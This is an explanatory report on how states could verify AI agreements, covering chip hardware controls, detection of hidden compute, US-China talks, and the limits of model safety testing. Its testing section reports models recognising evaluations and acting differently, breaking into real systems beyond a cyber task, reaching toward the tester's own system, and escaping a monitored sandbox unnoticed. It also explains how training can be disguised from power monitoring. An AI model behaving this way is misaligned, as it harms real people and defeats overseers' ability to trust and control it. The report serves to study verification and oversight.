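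A guarantee processor could be easier to inspect than an AI chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell, which has 208 billion transistors. It could be much smaller and come from an older production line, which makes larger parts that are easier to see. Since all traffic would have to pass through the guarantee processor, the two states could focus their inspections on it and the enclosure. They would still have to consider whether a sabotaged AI chip could send it false reports about the chip's work.

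If neither side trusts the other's factories, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each bloc. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one could not forge a statement unless the other had a matching flaw. The enclosure could also have two layers, one from each bloc. Third countries could rely on the result if they believed the two blocs were not colluding. In Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures, the cost rises from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, which a state could probably accept. But each bloc could halt the other's devices by making its own processor produce a mismatched output, for instance on a preset date.

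Such an arrangement is more necessary because there are two separate supply chains. The leading AI chips are mostly American designs made in Taiwan, while China is developing its own through Huawei and others. An American reporting function covers only American chips, so it reveals less about Chinese AI as China replaces them. Export bans would speed up that replacement, and Faisal reports that the bills in the defence package would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Once China relied on its own chips, Washington would need Chinese manufacturers to add a guarantee processor to them, and would have the same doubts about those manufacturers that Beijing has about Nvidia.

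### Who could switch the chips off

A foreign government may be able to stop a chip even if it contains no secret shutdown command. In a 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster proposed time-limited licences alongside location checks. A chip that depends on such a licence stops working if the issuer declines to renew it. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) noted that, in a server farm that blocks outside connections, remote-management technology would either do nothing or disable the chip entirely, depending on how the designer had set it. Blocking connections therefore protects the owner only if the designer set the technology to do nothing without them.

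Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the guarantee processor must also install an approved firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, or it blocks the AI chip. This keeps firmware with old security flaws from staying in use, but it also lets whoever approves the updates block the chip by withholding approval.

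They propose that a group of states could hold that power. The firmware would accept an update only with the required digital signatures. The choice of signatories determines both who can impose a new rule and who can stop the chips by letting the old firmware expire:

| Signatures required | Who could impose a rule that A rejects | Who could stop A's chips by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's maker | The maker, perhaps under orders from its government | The maker |
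| A and B | Nobody | A or B |
| Any three of A, B and three neutral states | Any three of the other four | Any three together |
| A, B and one of three neutral states | Nobody | A or B, or all three neutral states together |

Joint approval prevents B from imposing new rules on A, but on its own it does not prevent B from shutting down A's chips by refusing to sign an update. If the same update served both countries, refusing would also stop B's own chips. That would deter B only if it depended on those chips as heavily as A did.

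Aarne and Petrie consider keeping existing rules in force longer when states disagree, with a baseline set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, as a fallback. Petrie and colleagues likewise suggest that some work could be permanently exempt from restriction. A's hospitals could then keep using an approved model after the update expired, while large training runs stopped. However, if A found a flaw in the old firmware, it could refuse to approve the repair and keep exploiting the flaw for as long as the fallback kept the chips working. The two governments would have to decide how much useful work should continue during a dispute, and test the arrangement before either had thousands of chips that depended on it.

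### What could work on existing chips

Published opinions differ most on whether location checks are ready, although a version is already in use. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could of course track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November that it would require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for ordinary customers, but does not show that the tool would withstand a state with physical control of the chips.

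| Function | On existing chips | With new hardware | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report location | Software that uses the chip's existing keys | Keys that are harder to extract | In commercial use; untested against a determined state |
| Record work | Meters and network taps outside the chip | A guarantee processor with a view of the chip's internal state | External devices at the pilot stage; full design unbuilt |
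| Limit links between groups | Guarded network equipment | Ports that accept only listed chips | Mostly familiar parts, but no proven international system |
| Refuse forbidden work | Software licences, which the owner might remove | A guarantee processor, a protective enclosure and perhaps fuses | Some licence technology exists; state-resistant version unbuilt |

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is technically feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. Some of the parts, such as encrypted links between chips, are already being funded to meet demand for better protection of weights. A single enclosure can hold several AI chips, so engineers might be able to build one around an existing server before manufacturers redesign the chips. They would have to let power, cooling and data through the walls without giving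 an attacker a way in.

A mandate that new AI chips report or limit their own use would not cover existing chips. Suppose state A had a million chips when the mandate began, the total doubled every year, and every new chip complied. After three years the original million would be only an eighth of the total, but if A had kept them running, they could still do as much training as on the day the mandate began. An agreement would therefore need to put the old chips under guard, attach external devices to them or require A to destroy them.

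## Finding models and data centres that were not declared

B can put old chips under guard only if it knows where they are. Even if M passed every check, A could have a more dangerous model, N, that it never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements and conclude that inspectors who cannot find hidden sites can monitor only the compute a state chooses to show.

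A could run N at a secret site or inside a declared data centre, mixed in with permitted work. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems. B can put meters on a building it knows about, but it has to find a secret site from the traces the site leaves elsewhere.

### Unreported work in known data centres

At a known site B can use compute accounting. It estimates how many operations the chips performed, subtracts the work that A declared and verified by replay, and asks A to explain the rest. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and power readings suggest that they ran at 40% of capacity for 90 days:

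$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{25}$$

If B's estimate could be wrong by 5%, A could hide about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly half of what DeepSeek needed in late 2024 to train V3, the model behind R1. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes that training currently becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 would achieve what about 1.4 × 10²⁵ did two years earlier. A could probably train a model that would have been a strong general assistant and programmer in early 2025, but that model would be far behind the best ones of December 2026.

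Whether that breaks an agreement depends on the agreement's compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that ban training above a fixed number of operations. The strictest, MIRI's draft treaty, sets the limit at 10²⁴, and the others range from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷. The MIRI draft also bans using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. The unexplained compute is 16 times this lower limit, so A might gain more by using it to improve M than by training a new model.

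An error of 5% is also optimistic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, uses per operation. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. A can run its declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work, up to

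$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + E_{\text{spare}}}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

Here each *C* is a number of operations and each *r* is the energy per operation. *E*<sub>spare</sub> covers B's uncertainty about the power the chips draw when idle. Even if B confirms that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, its cost could be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, while hidden 8-bit operations cost as little as 0.51. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. Applied to the invented site, whose full capacity over 90 days is 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the results are:

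| What limits A | Hidden work as a share of capacity | At the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings, worst case | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Power readings, with a schedule the researchers built | at least 0.41 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Power readings, replay and every other restriction they considered | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| The assumed 5% error | 0.02 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

The worst case exceeds the chips' normal capacity because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. It assumes that every unknown favours A at once, which may not be possible. The measurements also come from single chips rather than a data centre. Still, if B relied on power readings alone, A could hide at least as much work as it declared. B can limit hidden work by reducing A's spare computing capacity. A fully occupied chip has no time for hidden work, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest switching off hardware that inspectors cannot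 otherwise account for.

B can also look for the pattern that training produces in a data centre's power draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that high power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. But when thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their power draw rises and falls accordingly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

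The best hiding method tested varied the amount of work in each step, which concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the meter still detected at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, hiding this way also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. These figures come from a model of a data centre, and the meter would miss work that lacks the rhythm of these steps.

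### Following the chips

B could look for a secret site by tracking the chips it would need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for buildings, because few companies can make the chips and many small sites can work together as one large site. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record every new chip and follow it to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for new production, which would leave only the chips made before the agreement to find.

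Using data from Epoch AI, an American research group, Koopmanschap and Barten report that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. These probably have many owners, but a million chips is roughly the most that unknown owners could assemble into one cluster. A state could also hide chips with a known owner, because sales records do not show where the owner put them.

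Smuggling makes the records even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for only about 282,000. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Another 111,000 seemed to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres, according to press reports, and it is unclear how many of those reached China.

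The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling the authorities and journalists miss. Epoch assumes that they detect between 10% and 80% of it, and bases its middle value of 25% partly on tax evasion. It combines this with a separate estimate based on the number of dealers selling the chips in China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reached a similar figure of around 140,000 chips for 2024, but Epoch borrowed part of its method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Customs data provide a more independent sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

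National totals are too uncertain to reveal a secret cluster. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply, including chips it rents abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate of how much compute China's AI industry needs came to nearly the same figure, but involved more guesswork. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be less than 0.4% of that supply. B would therefore need a register of individual chips that inspectors could compare with the machines.

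### Buildings, heat and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need so much cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts look for fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They estimate the cooling capacity from the size and number of the fans, use that to estimate the power use, and use the power to estimate the number of chips. On one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit.

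Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site holds about 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. If the same margin applied to the chips, the site could hold between 142,000 and 279,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can locate a site like this, but inspectors would still have to count the chips inside.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch finds most sites through announcements, news and public permits, mostly in the United States, so its coverage is a poor guide to how well it would find a site that a government wants to keep secret. Some buildings also lack visible cooling. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

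Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In the test they cite, software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a state actively hides a site, they cannot rule out that satellites would miss even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip site in the accounting example is therefore at the edge of what satellites can find, although it could do enough training in 90 days to break two of the four proposed limits.

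Thermal cameras can show whether a building is in use. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, which sells such surveys, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt data centre whose cooling units were installed but cold. A rival state would need permission for such a flight.

Heat from an underwater data centre would be much harder to detect. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculate that a current of only 0.17 metres per second could keep the sea surface above a 200-megawatt site within 0.3°C of normal. But few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables, so other states could watch them for signs of construction. Repairs would also be a problem underwater. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384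 chips. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would more likely use a mine or an ordinary-looking factory.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100 chips with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. BC Hydro, the power company in British Columbia, compared readings along its lines to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower's site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts.

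A careful cheat would put the chips inside a business that uses at least five times as much power as the chips do. Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 chips this way. Training with 10²⁶ operations over two years would take about 130 hiding places, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Smaller projects are harder to catch. By the same method, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations would need only two hiding places, and inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one.

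Parshall assumes that the inspectors can trust the meters, and leaves out sites with their own generators. A government looking for private offenders can often trust the meters, but B cannot, because A controls its own power companies and could alter their records. B would have to install meters on A's grid, which would also show B how much power A's factories and military bases use.

### People who know

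Every secret site needs people to build, supply and repair it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, since both have precedents and can uncover almost any kind of violation. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

An undeclared site is harder to hide when more people know about it. If 500 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, B has a more than 99% chance of hearing about it. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, B's chance falls to 39%. With only 50 people at that lower rate, it would be about 5%. A whistleblower also needs a safe way to reach B, and A's security service would be looking for any such channel. Interviews could help if inspectors chose whom to question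 and compared the answers, but A would decide who was available.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into networks without A's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that such evidence is hard for outsiders to check. It can also mislead, as when American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons. B could use a tip from a spy to choose where to send inspectors, who might find evidence that other governments would accept.

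### How independent the six layers are

Baker and colleagues combine most of these methods into six layers and call them largely independent. In their plan, each complete layer could verify compliance on its own, and satellite images are only a supplement.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Untrusted makers; old chips may need replacing |
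| Network taps | Traffic that does not match declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than A declared | Need replay on a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Few or loyal accomplices |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Accomplices who lie well |
| National intelligence | Any violation, without A's consent | Hard for third parties to check |

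The claim that the layers are independent holds best between the hardware layers and the human ones, since a forged chip signature does not stop a technician from talking. Within each group, the layers could easily fail together. A gap in the chip register weakens all three hardware layers at once, because no one can attach a tap or a meter to an unknown cluster, and its owner can block any reports from the chips. Taps and sensors may also rely on the same trusted cluster to analyse their data. A small project staffed by loyal officers offers few potential sources to whistleblower programmes, interviewers and spies.

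Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of exposing a secret site. If all six were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 98%. If the three hardware layers always failed together, and so did the three human ones, it would be 75%. The difference could decide whether A cheats. In the model Parshall uses, a rational state cheats only if its chance of being caught is below

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain} + \text{penalty}}$$

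If A expects to gain four times what it would lose if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 80% to deter it, so 98% would be enough but 75% would not. For now, B would have to rely mainly on the human layers. Baker and colleagues think these need little preparation, but they expect states to be able to get around the hardware layers until research has advanced considerably.

### Smaller models and scattered chips

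As training methods improve, secret projects will need fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Training it in 90 days at 40% utilisation requires about 32,000 chips. If efficiency triples each year, the same training will need about 10,700 chips after one year, close to the smallest site that satellites reliably find, and 3,600 after two. Parshall assumes that efficiency would improve by only 50% a year under an agreement like MIRI's draft. At that rate, the number of chips needed would take almost three years to fall to 10,000.

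Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models while states prepare defences against abilities that will later spread. Governments that needed more time could also limit chip production.

A developer can already spread a large training run over many sites, each too small for an agreement to monitor. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that a developer could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft agreement with less than $2 million of unmonitored hardware, the threshold in the EU's AI Act with $31 million, and the one in California's SB 53 with $3.8 billion. Rahman proposes registering chips by memory as well as speed, and adding whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and intelligence gathering. Using more sites also increases the developer's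 risk of being caught, because random inspections are more likely to find one of them and more electricians, landlords and technicians are involved.

An agreement that monitors only large training runs would also miss abilities that a model gains later. *The H20 Problem*, from the American think tank IFP, notes that developers now generate training data and improve models by trial and error on chips designed for running finished models. In much of this work, a model writes answers as it does for customers, so the work lacks the steady rhythm that reveals training.

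Instead of training N, A could copy M, remove the safeguards and run the copy in secret. A model with 744 billion weights fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which draws about as much power as ten American homes. Scher and Thiergart propose security strong enough to keep weights from leaving a monitored data centre. That could stop a thief or a disloyal employee, but A's government could make its copy before the monitoring began. A copy on one server could help plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. To run thousands of copies for research, A would need hundreds of servers or more, which B would have a better chance of finding.

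## Whether a true test result shows that a model is safe

If every check succeeds, B accepts that M answered 90 of the 500 questions correctly, that A's data centres run M, and that A has no hidden second model. The conclusions B can draw from the score then depend on the kind of claim A is making.

A capability claim is that M cannot do something, such as guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. To support it, A needs testers who tried hard to get that help from M, with its refusals removed, and failed. A behaviour claim is that M does not do something it could do, such as deceive its users. The evidence has to come from many realistic tasks, because bad behaviour may be rare. B would need about 30,000 tasks without deception to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, by the same arithmetic as for replayed answers. A safeguard claim is that users cannot obtain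 something from M even if M knows it. To support it, A needs attackers who tried to get past the whole system, including its filters and the security around the weights, and failed.

Different safety claims can be true of products that share the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, one of which has stricter filters on biology and cybersecurity. A commitment to the weights would not distinguish between them. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK institute (AISI) could still bypass the filters on every system it tested, although the time it needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours.

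Safeguards also matter less to a rival than to a customer. A's filters protect B from terrorists who use A's product, but they don't protect B from A, which can switch them off. B would therefore prefer a claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, which A may no longer be able to make. For example, Anthropic cannot say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It treats the model as if it could and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low.

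### A low score is only a lower limit

Testers may fail to draw out what a model can do because they word the questions badly, allow too little time or leave out a tool that a real user would have. A user can also ask the same question repeatedly. If M answers a question correctly one time in ten, five independent tries have a 41% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which helps a user who can recognise it.

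Refusals can also lower the score. For many of its biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Using a helpful-only version also complicates verification, because it has different weights and therefore a different hash. B would have to test both versions and replay some of the training to confirm that one came from the other.

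Tests can be too easy to show the limit of a model's abilities. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's own hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit from the results. It judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

High scores can mislead too, because a model may cheat. AISI describes a cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing system. B should therefore count M's correct answers and also read how M arrived at a sample of its answers.

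### Training for the test

B keeps the questions secret mainly because a developer that knows them can train its model to fail them. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself, which is normal for a company checking its own product, but a rival could not rule out that a developer in this position had trained its model for the test.

Even if B keeps its questions secret, A knows they will cover hazardous biology, so it could train M to do badly on anything that resembles a biology exam. B could add ordinary questions from nearby fields and check whether M scores suspiciously worse on the hazardous ones. But an honest developer might produce a similar gap by leaving dangerous papers out of the training data.

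Brief retraining could help distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but doesn't show it. Suppose B retrains a copy of M on a few dozen worked examples that contain none of the test answers, and its score rises from 18% to 40%. In that case, M probably had the knowledge already. If the score hardly moves, the knowledge is more likely to be missing, though better retraining might still find it. B could do this in a jointly guarded data centre that releases only the two scores and erases the retrained copy.

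### When a model recognises the test

Even if A is honest, M may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and act differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

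In 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and can believe it without behaving differently.

Anthropic's own measure is closer to what B needs to know. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity to judge whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. They found clear signs of this in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures but objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, B would not know how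 far to adjust a test result.

Experiments that edit a model's written reasoning suggest that some models behave well partly because they think someone is checking. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker reports that models acted covertly more often after researchers removed passages about being in a test, and less often after researchers inserted such passages. The edits did not account for all of the behaviour.

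The opposite can also happen. In a cyber test that AISI ran in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

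Evaluation awareness threatens claims about a model's behaviour most. It would affect M's biology score only if M deliberately gave wrong answers, and Anthropic found no case of deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. The 25 experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed on whether scenarios staged to tempt a model into misbehaving provide meaningful evidence.

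Testers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is changing its behaviour because it is being watched, but this is becoming less informative as models solve harder problems without writing any reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. In a separate test, AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

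### Changes after the test

A test result describes a model on one date. METR (2026) observed an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the finished model 47 days later. METR could reasonably treat the early version as a guide to the final one, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to mislead it. B would have to assume that A might use a similar gap to add whatever the test had looked for.

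Further training would change M's hash and so alert B, but new tools, better instructions or more time to reason would not. An agreement could cover these changes by limiting how A uses M. For example, if B tested M with a search engine and up to 20,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the result would apply only within those limits, and A would need a new test before exceeding them.

Some problems also appear only after long use. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American think tank IST, reports that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it more widely. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use inside the company. A test lasting a few days would probably miss similar behaviour in M.

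### Better evidence that leaves the weights with A

B can test the model on new, secret questions without having the weights, for example through an enclave that neither side can tamper with. This makes it harder to train the model for the test, but does little about evaluation awareness, because the new questions are still recognizable as a test.

Several parties could test M, again without receiving the weights. If each of three testers had a 40% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it about 6% of the time. The actual chance would be higher because evaluators borrow one another's methods. Testers with different backgrounds, such as a Chinese virologist and an American software engineer, would help more than a third team using the same questions.

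Gathering evidence from a model's internal activity requires equipment that can read the weights, but B does not need to remove them from the site. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In Mythos 5.1, it found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without writing that it did, and behaved well anyway. It also found cases where the model apparently thought its surroundings were fake and took a forbidden action. Anthropic mostly chose transcripts that its monitors had already flagged, so the findings do not show how common either pattern is. In a jointly guarded data centre, the tool could release only the number of suspicious cases. But the two states would have to agree on who builds it, since a tool built by A might overlook things and one built by B might extract secrets.

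Incident reports do not require access to the weights either, and they show how a model behaves outside planned tests. They can also change a developer's judgement. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents during cyber tests.

A true test result may be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The company found a fourth only when it was gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had asked METR for outside scrutiny and still missed a case at first. A state that preferred not to find incidents could search less thoroughly. B would therefore learn more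 from a report that A publishes than from the absence of one.

A safety case is a structured argument that sets out a safety claim, the steps that support it and the evidence for each step. Reviewers can then challenge the weakest step. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's argument about misaligned AI from the written document alone, so this kind of review can also work without the weights. B could believe more of the argument if A attached facts that B had already verified, such as M's score, its hash and the limits on its tools. B would still have to trust A's statements about its intentions or its staff's discipline.

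### Where to set the limit

The 20% limit in the example needs a justification. One way to choose a limit is to compare models with people. Anthropic uses a virology test on which human experts averaged 22.1% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. If B's questions were about as hard, a 20% limit would be just below the expert average, and the leading models would already be far above it. But a model with a high score may still give poor help in the laboratory. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found errors of scale and invented figures that users often failed to catch unless they knew how to challenge the model. Trials in which novices plan a harmless task of similar difficulty, with and without the model, would better show which score corresponds to real danger.

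Companies can leave room for judgement about whether a test result crosses a safety threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is still below the company's next biological threshold, which covers novel weapons, but asks what result would have crossed it. Rival states would need to settle that question before the test, or each would suspect the other of changing the threshold to suit the result.

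A precise limit also needs a margin for chance. Suppose M would answer exactly 20% of B's whole question pool correctly, which breaks the limit. If passing meant fewer than 100 correct answers out of 500, M would still pass about 48% of the time. Lowering the maximum to 84 would cut that to about 4%, but an acceptable model with a true rate of 18% would then pass only 26% of the time, and M would fail with its actual score of 90. With 2,000 questions and a maximum of 370 correct answers, the model at 20% would pass about 5% of the time and the model at 18% about 73%, but B would have to write four times as many questions and keep them all secret.

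Both sides also have to run the same version of the test. When Anthropic updated its software for the virology test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% while Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but a similar change could take M from 18% to over 20%. A and B could try out a version on open-weight models and then commit to it with a hash.

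A and B could also agree on two thresholds. For instance, a score above 15% could require more testing and a meeting of specialists, while a score above 20% could require A to stop using M until it had removed the ability or both sides had accepted new safeguards. A small error in the score would then do less harm. They would need to decide what happens if M's weights stay the same but better testing raises its score from 18% to 23%. A would not have broken any promise, but B would have learned that M was more dangerous than both had thought. If the agreement punished A for the higher score, A would have a reason to oppose better tests.

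## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what stands in the way

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. As published, none of these agreements requires verification, so neither state has to declare its models, admit an inspector or prove a test result.

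### Three summits in 2026

President Trump and President Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but does not mention AI. TNW, a technology news site, reports that Trump confirmed on the flight home that AI "guardrails" and sales of Nvidia's H200 chip had been on the agenda, but no signed text followed. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides also discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally create one.

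US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI when they met in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes candid and constructive exchanges during trade consultations. Both men are economic officials, so any later work on verification would need different participants.

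Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, made both ideas official. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council used almost the same wording, with "AI" in place of "SI". The quoted sentences do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

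On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether this dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China was willing to keep talking with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). If the talks ever cover inspections, Beijing may therefore prefer an international inspectorate to a purely bilateral one.

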